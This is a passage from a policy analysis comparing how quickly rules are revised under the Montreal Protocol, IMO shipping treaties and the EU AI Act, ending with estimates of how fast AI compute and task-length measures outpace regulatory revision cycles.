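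Secrecy makes the replacement harder to plan. If only one family of curves is weak, many organisations could switch to a stronger one as an easy interim measure and take longer over the rest. Without official confirmation, they have to treat everything as equally urgent or rely on Valsorda's inference, which may be wrong. There are good reasons not to publish an attack while most of the internet is exposed to it, but naming the affected methods would reveal much less, and Valsorda's guess is already public.

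The government may extend this secrecy to future research. According to Soghoian, Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA had already shut down the companies' AI work on cryptography and had proposed rules for any that continues, including security clearances and a first look at the findings. The day before, Anthropic and OpenAI had argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Outsiders broke Rainbow and SIKE before either became a standard because they were free to attack the schemes and publish what they found. If only people with clearances can now use the strongest codebreaking tools, NIST's next public competition will test its candidates less thoroughly than the last one did.

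## The Montreal Protocol and shipping rules: treaty changes that need no new ratification

On 7 December 1995, the members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, tightened several of its limits. According to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), most of the changes bound every member from 5 August 1996. No government had to ratify them. Normally each government must separately accept a change to a treaty, often with its parliament's approval, and a government that does nothing stays bound by the old text. Under the Montreal Protocol and the main shipping treaties, most technical changes take effect without this step. This can save years once the members have agreed on a change, but it does much less to help them reach agreement.

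### Two ways to change the Montreal Protocol

The *Montreal Protocol* lists chemicals and sets a schedule for cutting the production and use of each group. Members can tighten the schedule for a listed chemical through an "adjustment". An adjustment must be based on expert assessments, and members must receive the proposal at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. They must first try to reach consensus. If they cannot, a two-thirds majority can adopt the adjustment. The UN then notifies governments, and the adjustment normally takes effect six months later. It binds every member, including any that voted against it.

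Adding a chemical requires an "amendment", which binds only the countries that ratify it.

Members used both procedures in London in June 1990. The original treaty required industrialised countries only to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. In March 1988, a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that the ozone layer was thinning over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. In London, members adjusted the schedule to end CFC use by 2000. They also adopted an amendment adding other chemicals to the treaty, including the solvent carbon tetrachloride.

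The adjustment took effect in March 1991, so the revision lag for CFCs was three years, although the last stage of the new schedule was nine years away. The European Community did not approve the amendment until that December. *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* (EEC Council, 1991) notes that the adjustment needed no approval.

| Meeting | Adjustment took effect | Months after meeting | Amendment took effect | Months after meeting |
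|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | March 1991 | 8 | August 1992 | 25 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | September 1993 | 10 | June 1994 | 19 |
| Vienna, December 1995 | August 1996 | 8 | none | |
| Montreal, September 1997 | June 1998 | 9 | November 1999 | 26 |
| Beijing, December 1999 | July 2000 | 8 | February 2002 | 27 |
| Montreal, September 2007 | May 2008 | 8 | none | |
| Kigali, October 2016 | none | | January 2019 | 27 |
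| Quito, November 2018 | June 2019 | 7 | none | |

Adjustments took effect after about eight months on average and amendments after about two years. The difference is larger in practice because an amendment at first binds only the countries that have already ratified it. The United States ratified the Kigali Amendment in October 2022, six years after its adoption.

Slow ratification explains only some of the long gaps in the table. The 1997 amendment was due in January 1999 but took effect ten months late because fewer than 20 members had ratified it by then. The Kigali Amendment had the 20 ratifications it needed by November 2017 but didn't take effect until January 2019, the earliest date the negotiators had allowed.

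The Kigali Amendment covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products. HFCs don't damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controlling them in 2009, and members argued for seven years before they agreed. The controls took effect nearly ten years after the proposal, and might have done so about a year and a half sooner if members could have used an adjustment instead. Some later updates should be easier, because the amendment lets members use adjustments to change the figures for how strongly each gas warms the climate (UK government, *Kigali Amendment*, 2024).

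### The standing panels

Since 1990, members have had to assess the Protocol's controls at least every four years, after convening expert panels to advise them. One panel covers the state of the ozone layer, a second covers the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and the third covers the available substitutes and their costs. The panel on substitutes also reports every year.

This probably shortens the starting delay. When scientists find that a chemical does more harm than expected, specialists who already follow the industry can say how soon the industry could stop using it. The EU's chemical classification list also relies on a standing committee of scientists, but the Protocol's panels consider cost and feasibility too.

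Members of the Montreal Protocol don't have to act on the regular reports they receive. They made no adjustments to the treaty between December 1999 and September 2007, although its assessment panels published a full assessment in 2002. That may have been reasonable, since industrialised countries had already stopped making most of the chemicals that do the worst damage to the ozone layer.

### At sea, silence counts as consent

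The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, at first followed the usual treaty procedure. Amendments to its 1960 safety convention, SOLAS (Safety of Life at Sea), could take effect only after two-thirds of member states accepted them. IMO adopted amendments in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances, according to IMO's *Conventions*. In 1974 the members put all six into a new convention, which took effect in 1980, 14 years after IMO adopted the first amendments.

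The 1974 convention reversed the default through "tacit acceptance", under which an amendment to most of the technical parts is accepted after a set period, normally two years and never less than one, unless enough states object. More than a third of the member states can block it, as can states whose combined fleets make up at least half the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise, it takes effect six months after the period ends. A state that objected isn't bound, but its ships may still have to follow the new rule in other countries' ports.

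Harbour pilots, for example, often board a moving ship by climbing a rope ladder up its side. In June 2025, IMO's safety committee adopted stricter rules for these ladders and related equipment. The rules will take effect on 1 January 2028, two and a half years after adoption, unless enough states object by July 2027 to block them. IMO's *Voluntary Early Implementation of the Amendments to SOLAS Regulation V/23* (2025) invites governments to apply them sooner.

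According to IMO, amendments generally take effect within 18 to 24 months under tacit acceptance. The contrast with the 1960 convention is strong evidence that the procedure matters. The same organisation had adopted the six failed amendments to that convention, and its members wanted them enough to include them all in the new one. The amendments probably failed because too many governments never got round to sending a formal acceptance.

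IMO still needs express acceptance to change its founding treaty. Changes it adopted in November 1993 took effect in November 2002, according to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*. Some changes never take effect. i-law's *1971 (Tanks) Amendments* still lists as not in force the limits on oil tank size that were adopted under an earlier pollution treaty.

### Slowing down on purpose

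By 1991 SOLAS amendments could take effect reliably, and IMO's safety committee agreed that year that they should do so only once every four years. The committee later let the practice lapse, then restored it in May 2014 in IMO's *Guidance on Entry into Force of Amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* (2014). The effective dates set so far are 1 January of 2020, 2024 and 2028.

IMO doesn't explain in the guidance why it wanted a cycle. The most likely reason is that frequent changes create work, since each one can require new national laws, certificates, equipment and training. In 2015, IMO's council agreed on a draft resolution against unnecessary administrative burdens on seafarers, shipowners and governments, according to Marine Link (2015), whose report does not mention the cycle.

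The four-year cycle can delay an amendment considerably, because one adopted less than 18 months before the next start date normally has to wait for the one after. A rule adopted in June 2026 can take effect in January 2028, about a year and a half later, but one adopted that August would normally wait until January 2032, almost five and a half years. If adoptions were spread evenly over the four years, the average wait would be 42 months, while the legal minimum is 18. The committee can shorten the wait by finishing work before the cut-off. For example, it adopted amendments on ships' distress radio in May 2026, and they take effect in January 2028, according to *IMO MSC 111*, a summary by DNV, a company that inspects and certifies ships.

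IMO allows exceptions to the cycle after a serious accident or near miss if the current rules could not prevent similar ones across much of the world fleet. It also allows them to keep up with changes in other international rules. The cycle lets a shipowner plan one refit instead of three, and the exceptions mean an urgent safety rule need not wait for the next date. But a useful rule with no accident behind it may wait for years.

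### Dangerous goods: an update every two years

Every two years, a committee of experts revises the UN's model rules for transporting dangerous goods, which range from explosives to batteries. Separate bodies then carry the changes into the rules for ships, aircraft, roads and railways. IMO exempts its dangerous goods code from the four-year cycle so that the code can keep up with the UN revisions. *Regulatory News*, from the American ship inspection company ABS, describes one set of changes IMO made to match the UN rules.

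The table tracks the entries for sodium-ion batteries, a cheaper alternative to lithium batteries. It starts when CATL, a large Chinese manufacturer, presented its first commercial sodium-ion battery.

| Step | Date | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| CATL presents its battery | July 2021 | |
| UN committee adds entries to the model rules | December 2022 | 1 year 5 months |
| IMO adopts matching entries for ships | May 2024 | 1 year 5 months |
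| Ships may use the new entries | January 2025 | 7 months |
| Ships must use them | January 2026 | 1 year |

A two-year cycle therefore produced a revision lag of about four and a half years at sea. The UN committee acted quickly, and most of the lag came from copying its decision into the shipping code and waiting for it to take effect.

National law can take even longer to change. In December 2020 the UN committee agreed changes that European road hauliers had to follow by July 2023. The US Department of Transportation did not adopt them until April 2024, through its own rulemaking, and by then the committee had completed another revision. The committee reviews the model rules on a fixed schedule, but each government decides when to adopt the changes.

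### How much of the speed comes from the procedure?

The Montreal Protocol had advantages that a faster procedure can't provide. By 1990 most governments agreed that CFCs had to be phased out, and chemical companies had substitutes for many uses. Fairly few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, had announced in 1988 that it would stop. In London, members also set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. Adjustments were easier to accept because they applied only to chemicals that members had already agreed to control.

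Methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil, went through the same procedure but had fewer good substitutes. In 1997, members adjusted its end date in industrialised countries to 2005, and the change took effect within nine months. But they also allowed exemptions for "critical" uses, and American strawberry growers were still receiving them in 2016, more than a decade after the end date.

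The two SOLAS conventions make a cleaner comparison, because the type of rule and the organisation stayed much the same. They support the fairly narrow conclusion that tacit acceptance greatly shortens the time between adoption and entry into force. IMO's attempt to regulate greenhouse gases from ships shows that much can go wrong before adoption.

### The net-zero vote

In 2023, IMO's members agreed that international shipping should reach net-zero emissions by or around 2050. In April 2025, its environment committee approved the Net-Zero Framework to put this into practice. The framework would limit the greenhouse gases from each unit of energy in a ship's fuel. A ship over the limit would have to buy "remedial units", and the money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries.

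The framework was drafted as an amendment to MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships. MARPOL also uses tacit acceptance. States get at least ten months to object, and an amendment takes effect six months after that. Adoption in October 2025 could therefore have brought the framework into force in 2027.

At the October meeting, the United States asked to replace tacit acceptance with express acceptance by two-thirds of the treaty's members. It argued that a slower procedure suited such a divisive proposal, according to Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules*. Brazil replied that "explicit acceptance sometimes simply does not work". The shipowners' association BIMCO points out in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that the draft's fixed dates assumed tacit acceptance. Under the slower procedure, some requirements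 might have been due to apply before the framework was in force.

On 17 October, Saudi Arabia proposed adjourning for a year, and the committee agreed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. It therefore never voted on the American request. S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025) reports that the committee had backed the framework by 63 votes to 16 in April. China, India and Panama, which had voted for it, backed the delay, while Japan and Greece abstained. The US government had threatened the framework's supporters with sanctions, port fees and other penalties.

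Tacit acceptance may have made adoption harder. Under the old procedure, opponents could let an amendment pass and then not accept it. Under tacit acceptance, they have to stop it at the vote or organise a large group of objectors afterwards. Supporters also had reason to fear a narrow win, because states with half the world's tonnage could still have blocked the framework, as The Maritime Executive's *IMO fails to adopt and adjourns for one year* explains. A few countries, such as Panama and Liberia, register a large share of that tonnage.

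Some governments also objected that the framework left important future details to IMO's staff without enough control by member states, according to King & Spalding's *Impacts of postponed IMO vote on global carbon pricing rules on shipping*.

When the committee met again after the year's delay, from 30 November to 4 December 2026, it agreed on an outline for a new text instead of voting on the framework. The text is to be negotiated in April 2027. According to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026), several delegations had begun to argue that compulsory payments did not belong in this part of MARPOL. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the new rules would take effect in 2029, with the first compliance period starting in January 2030. Under the original plan, ships would have started complying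 in 2028.

The outline is also weaker than the framework, because it replaces two sets of emissions targets with a single one that would split in two at an unspecified date. Companies could also meet their targets by investing in cleaner shipping projects and keep any profits, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The outline may still not win enough votes.

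IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote, arguing that members still have to work together to write guidelines and set up checks on fuels. His concern is reasonable, since a rule that major shipping countries resent could be hard to enforce. But shipowners have to order ships and fuel suppliers have to build plants years ahead, and both are now less sure what the rules will require. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) says most countries supported the framework's core design and a handful blocked progress.

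IMO's members had formally agreed on the aim in 2023, as the Montreal Protocol's members had on CFCs. The bigger difference was probably the cost and availability of substitutes. In Singapore in September 2025, replacing a tonne of ordinary ship fuel with renewable methanol cost about $1,900, roughly four times the price of the fuel, according to S&P Global's figures. Biofuels made up only 1.2% of the fuel that ships reported using in 2025. The framework also went well beyond a normal MARPOL amendment, because it would have created a large international fund.

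The October adjournment also delayed three other amendments that almost nobody opposed, including stricter air pollution limits in the Northeast Atlantic, because IMO had bundled them with the framework. The committee adopted the Northeast Atlantic limits separately at its next regular session, in spring 2026, about six months late.

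## The EU AI Act: late standards, a fast code and an amended law

In 2026 the EU amended its AI Act to postpone the rules for high-risk AI, partly because the standards for those systems were late. The amendment took less than eight months. Only one of the standards has legal effect so far, almost three and a half years after the Commission requested it. A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models took just over nine months to write.

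The AI Act became law in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and sets stricter requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, help the police or control critical infrastructure. Companies that provide these systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and make sure people can oversee the systems. Separate requirements apply to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The Act describes most of these requirements in broad terms, so companies depend on standards, codes and guidance for the technical detail.

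### One standard with legal effect

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards more than a year before the Act became law. Its request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The deadlines below come from *AI Act*, a timeline by the European Parliament's research service. The approval date comes from CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

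| Step | Date | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Commission requests the standards | May 2023 | |
| First deadline passes | April 2025 | 1 year 11 months |
| Commission updates the request | June 2025 | 2 months |
| Second deadline passes | August 2025 | 2 months |
| CEN and CENELEC approve the first standard | June 2026 | 10 months |
| Commission cites it | October 2026 | 4 months |

The standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The research service gives the publication date as October 2026, but that is when the Commission cited the standard. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October.

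EN 18286 missed its first deadline by more than a year, yet it took 3.4 years from request to citation, compared with an average of about 4.4 years for harmonised standards. As with radio equipment, that first deadline was unrealistic, because it allowed 23 months for work that takes 3.1 years on average. The second deadline was only two months away when the Commission updated its request.

The Commission's early request for standards gave the committees a head start, but they had to work from a draft law that was still changing. The Commission's 2024 work programme for standards included a plan to revise the request, and the revision came ten months after the Act became law.

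Quality management was also probably one of the easier subjects. EN 18286 sets out how a provider should organise its work, such as how it documents a system and controls changes to it. Companies have followed similar standards for decades, including ISO 13485 for medical devices. The remaining standards have to deal with the AI system itself. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point out that AI is hard to standardise because its behaviour is partly random and depends on data. A tester can check whether a hoist brake stops a given load within a given distance, but software that ranks job applicants may score the same CV differently on two attempts, and its error rate depends on whose CVs the tester chooses. A committee therefore has to agree on the test data and the number of attempts before it can set a pass mark.

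In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. The measures allowed small groups of experts to finish the most delayed drafts, and allowed a standard to be published after a favourable vote at the public enquiry stage, without the usual second vote. This may have helped. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, reported in February that work had accelerated significantly since December.

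The other standards were still in development in October 2026. The rules for hiring software and similar uses now apply from 2 December 2027. For the remaining standards to be cited by then, CEN and CENELEC would have to deliver them by about March 2027 if the Commission takes its recent average of 0.7 years to cite a standard. If it takes about three months, as it did after EN 18286 was published, they have until early September. On either schedule, providers would receive the legal benefit of the standards just as their duties began, with no time to adapt their products.

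The Act also lets the Commission adopt common specifications when standards are late, but the Commission proposed a postponement instead. That's understandable, since to write the specifications it would have had to settle the same questions about testing with fewer experts.

### The Ombudsman's findings on transparency

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about the Commission's oversight of the AI standards. It was concerned that private bodies were writing far-reaching rules without enough transparency, inclusiveness or accountability. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, decided the case on 25 November 2026 and announced the result on 27 November.

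The European Ombudsman found no maladministration, according to the summary in her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. She also noted its efforts to involve civil society more. But she stressed that the procedures for writing such important standards should be transparent, and suggested ways the Commission could encourage the standards bodies to open them up. The announcement, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), therefore sounds more critical than the decision.

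The decision covers only the Commission, because the Ombudsman has no authority over private bodies such as CEN. It came six weeks after the Commission cited EN 18286, so any changes can affect only later standards.

More transparency need not delay those standards much. Publishing minutes and lists of participants takes little time, although consulting more people on each draft would take longer. Transparency matters more here than for hoist brakes because some of the choices are political. For example, the people writing a standard may have to decide how much more often hiring software is allowed to wrongly reject women than men. Dropping a vote to speed up the work makes it more important that outsiders can see who made such choices.

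### A code written in nine months

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, organised the drafting of the code. Work began with an online meeting on 30 September 2024. Nearly 1,000 participants from AI companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere joined four working groups. Thirteen independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, chaired the groups and wrote the text. They published three drafts for comment, held separate workshops with the companies that make the models, and released the final version on 10 July 2025.

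The code came out ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. The duties it explains began to apply about three weeks later, on 2 August, but the Commission could not fine companies for breaching them until a year after that. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. The safety chapter is for the most capable models, and its signatories agree to assess severe risks, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

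The code was probably finished quickly mainly because its chairs could decide what to change after each round of comments, whereas a CEN committee has to find a text that enough national standards bodies will vote for. The chairs also had less need to satisfy every company, because signing was voluntary. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

This procedure produces a text with less legal effect than a standard. The Act gives a presumption of conformity to companies that follow harmonised standards or common specifications, but not to those that follow a code. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law that amended the AI Act, describes codes as having "limited legal effect". A company can use the code to help show that it complies, but the Commission doesn't have to presume that it does. This seems right for a text that a small group of experts wrote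 in nine months, without the votes and checks that a standard needs.

The original Act let the Commission approve a code through an implementing act, which would have given the code general validity across the EU. The 2026 amendment removed that power, and the Commission now publishes its assessment of whether a code is adequate. The change makes codes easier to replace but also confirms that they have a lower status than standards.

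A harmonised standard is unlikely to replace the code soon. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, according to Parliament's research service. If the Commission began preparing a request now and every stage took the average time, the first standard would gain legal effect in early 2033.

The code therefore needs a way to stay current. The Act directs the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of codes, particularly as standards emerge, but sets no timetable. The safety chapter requires each signatory to reassess its safety framework, the document that explains how it manages severe risks, at least once a year. This lets a company update its tests without waiting for a new code. But the companies then choose most of the changes themselves, and a company that finds a test inconvenient has some reason to replace it with an easier one.

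The first version of the code took nine months to write. The Commission does not appear to have revised it since July 2025, so the speed of an update is still unknown. An update could be quicker because most of the text already exists, or harder because companies that accepted the first version might not accept a stricter one.

### How Parliament and Council moved the dates

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), published on 19 November, proposed postponing the high-risk rules. Sources differ on when Parliament and the Council adopted the change. Parliament's research service gives the date as 29 May 2026, but the signed text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), records Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June, and is dated 8 July. The amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into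 force on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk rules would have applied.

| | Quality management standard | Code of practice | Amended law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal start | May 2023 | September 2024 | November 2025 |
| Adopted | June 2026 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | October 2026 | August 2025 | July 2026 |
| Making time | 3 years 1 month | 9 months | 7½ months |

The standard took about five times as long to make as the amendment. If the need for the amendment became clear when the first standards deadline passed in April 2025, its revision lag was about 15 months, including a starting delay of nearly seven months. That is unusually fast for a statute, but moving a date doesn't require developing a test method, and everyone involved knew that many of the high-risk rules would apply in August 2026 if they failed to agree.

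The amendment also adds one substantial new rule, a ban from 2 December 2026 on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. General image tools are exempt if their providers have adequate safeguards against this. The Commission's November proposal had no such ban. Parliament and Council added it after users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, produced large numbers of these images around the new year. The revision lag was about 11 months counting from then, or more than seven years counting from the first widely known "nudifying" app in 2019. The EU could act quickly in 2026 partly because a bill to amend the Act was already under way.

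The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and law enforcement. They apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months, for AI that performs a safety function in regulated products such as lifts.

The Commission originally wanted the rules to apply six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than the dates now in the law. Parliament and Council preferred fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around. However, the rules can no longer apply earlier if the standards are ready early.

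### Was the postponement justified?

According to the amendment's preamble, the rules were postponed mainly because standards, common specifications and guidance were late, as were the national authorities responsible for enforcement. Applying the rules anyway would have raised companies' costs and might have led countries to interpret them differently. In June, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the final vote, presented the postponement as a way to prevent legal uncertainty. Members approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

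The case for delay is strongest for regulated products. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it also follows standards or common specifications covering all the Act's technical requirements for such AI. No such standards or specifications existed when the amendment passed. If they had still been missing in August 2027, when the rules for these products were originally due to apply, more manufacturers would have needed an outside inspection, possibly from organisations that no authority had yet approved for the work.

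The argument is weaker for hiring software. Its providers can assess their own systems under the Act with or without a standard, and they have known the general requirements since 2024. Without the delay, they would have faced uncertainty, but job applicants now have to wait another 16 months for protections such as better data and human oversight.

The delay will also have effects after it ends, because the high-risk rules generally don't apply to a system already on the market on the starting date unless its design later changes significantly. A company that launches a CV-screening product in November 2027, for example, can keep selling the same model after 2 December without meeting the new requirements. The postponement therefore exempts another 16 months' worth of products. Many AI products change often, so the exemption may not last long, but it gives companies a reason to avoid redesigning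 an old system even when a new design would be safer. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

Parliament and Council could have reduced this drawback by postponing the rules while keeping August 2026 as the cut-off for the exemption. Products launched during the delay would then have had to comply once the rules applied. That would have let companies wait for standards without rewarding them for launching just before the deadline.

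*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment gave the EU more time but made mostly cosmetic changes. Most of the requirements did survive. If they are excessive, the later date only postpones the problem, but if they are sound, the EU was right to keep them, and the remaining problem is whether the standards will arrive in time.

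The amendment is also a precedent for the Cyber Resilience Act, whose application date only Parliament and Council can change. If they took eight months again, the Commission would have to propose a postponement by about April 2027 to stop that law from applying in full that December.

### Changing the compute threshold

General-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities" face the Act's strictest safety duties. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The Commission can change this threshold by delegated act, and must do so when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make a change necessary. It does not appear to have used this power so far, and the 2026 amendment left the threshold unchanged.

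The public usually has four weeks to comment on a new threshold. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, one month longer than for most delegated acts, and either can extend this period by three months.

| | If both waive objections | Normal period | Extended period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public comments | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Time for objections | a few days or more | 3 months | 6 months |
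| Total | just over 1 month | about 4 months | about 7 months |

The one-month total is possible only if Parliament and the Council both tell the Commission almost immediately that they will not object. The AI Act lacks the urgency procedure that lets some delegated acts apply at once.

These totals leave out drafting, consultation with national experts, translation and seasonal breaks. The one-year postponement of the radio security rules is a better guide to how long a simple change takes. It took five months from the experts' approval to publication, with a normal two-month objection period. At that pace, a new AI threshold would take about six months from the same point. It would take longer if countries disagreed about the number, which seems likely because the threshold determines which companies must follow the strictest rules.

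The Commission can sometimes deal with a particular model without changing the threshold. It can designate a model below the threshold if it finds that the model is as capable as those above it, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to such models. A company can also argue that its model, though above the threshold, doesn't pose the risks the rules are meant for. These options make an outdated threshold less harmful, but someone has to examine each model separately, as with the FAA's "No Smoking" exemptions.

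### California's yearly advice

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, also uses a compute threshold. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The state's Department of Technology can't change these definitions itself, but by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, it must advise the legislature on whether to update them.

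A new Californian law normally passes by September and applies from the following January. If the legislature accepted the department's first recommendations, the new definitions would probably apply from January 2028, a year after the advice. Legislators can make an urgent law apply immediately, but only with a two-thirds majority in both houses.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required a state agency to update by regulation, every year, the definition of the models the bill covered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, mainly for other reasons, and the later SB 53 left decisions about updating the definition to the legislature.

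The European Commission could probably change its threshold sooner than California could, but it has no deadline for considering a change. The AI Act requires a yearly review of its banned practices and its list of high-risk uses, but not of the threshold. California's department must review its definitions every year, so an outdated number is less likely to go unnoticed there. But the legislature can ignore the department's advice, and a yearly review doesn't guarantee a change, as the FCC's broadband benchmark shows.

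The EU could fix the gap in its system without another amendment. The Commission could commit to publishing a yearly decision on whether to change the threshold and explaining its choice, even if it keeps the current number.

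## What update speed AI oversight would need

A yearly review of a technical rule is enough only if what the rule depends on doesn't change too much in a year. For AI, that could be the amount of computing power available or the length of the tasks that models can complete. Both have been growing exponentially, so it's possible to estimate how outdated a rule becomes while a regulator revises it.

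### How much changes during a revision

If a quantity doubles every *D* months and a rule takes *L* months to revise, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) during the revision. For example, a quantity that doubles every nine months will double twice during an 18-month revision, growing fourfold.

Conversely, if a rule works until the quantity has grown by a factor of *k*, the longest acceptable lag is *D* × log₂(*k*), where log₂(*k*) is the number of doublings needed to reach *k* (two for fourfold growth, three for eightfold).

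In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. The average European harmonised standard takes 73 months to gain legal effect, long enough at that rate for about 280-fold growth. If the Commission cut the average to its target of 48 months, the growth would still be about 40-fold. A rule that works only up to fourfold growth would need replacing within 18 months.

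More tolerance helps only a little, because each doubling of *k* adds *D* months. A rule that tolerated eightfold growth would last 27 months instead of 18. To last 73 months, a rule would need a number that still made sense after 280-fold growth, and that number would probably be badly wrong when the rule took effect.

The interval between reviews also matters, because an old rule stays in force until its replacement applies. By then, the evidence behind the old rule is as old as the review interval plus the revision time. California's Department of Technology must give advice every year, and new definitions would probably apply a year after the advice, so a definition could rest on two-year-old evidence by the time it was replaced. At a nine-month doubling time, that means sixfold growth. To stay within fourfold growth with yearly reviews, the state would have six months to adopt each change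 and bring it into force.

### Task length grows faster than computing power

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a human expert would need. Most of the tasks involve software. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend. The doubling time for task length depends heavily on the trend's starting year.

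| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth in 48 months | Growth in 73 months | Longest lag for fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold | 9 months | 40-fold | 280-fold | 18 months |
| Task length, since 2019 | 196 days | 175-fold | 2,600-fold | 13 months |
| Task length, since 2023 | 131 days | 2,300-fold | 130,000-fold | 9 months |
| Task length, since 2024 | 89 days | 87,000-fold | 33 million-fold | 6 months |

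The larger numbers in this table are not forecasts. METR put the task length for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, at a little over five hours. Growth of 130,000-fold would raise that to more than 300 working years, too long to use in any test. The last column requires far less extrapolation because it extends only two doublings ahead.

The choice between the rows depends partly on whether progress has sped up permanently. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures, around the time companies began training models to reason at length before answering. It found none on the fourth, which used WeirdML, a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But progress on that test is still fast. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the results into task lengths and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, although a language model estimated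 how long the tasks would take people.

METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is similar, at 4.3 months, and it seems fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. At 4.3 months per doubling, a rule that tolerates fourfold growth in task length needs replacing within about nine months.

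### Why growth in a measure is not growth in risk

The drift calculation estimates how far the technology has moved from a rule's assumptions, but it can't estimate how much harm will follow. AI doesn't become nine times as dangerous when computing power grows ninefold, or a hundred times as dangerous when task length grows a hundredfold.

Even equal multiples of the same measure can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no measure of AI ability works like a thermometer, on which each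 extra degree is the same amount of heat. If that's right, the value of *k* has to come from the rule itself. A regulator can ask at what task length a particular safety test stops being informative, but not how much "more capable" AI may become in general.

Benchmarks may also exaggerate what models do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. Naam also found that real tasks at OpenAI lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

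This is a good reason to allow longer lags for rules about AI in ordinary work, such as an office assistant that must handle vague instructions and missing files. It is a weaker reason to allow them for rules about misuse, because an attacker can choose tasks the model is good at, run it many times and ignore the failures. Results on well-defined tasks may therefore be a better guide to the risk of misuse.

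### What happened in 2026

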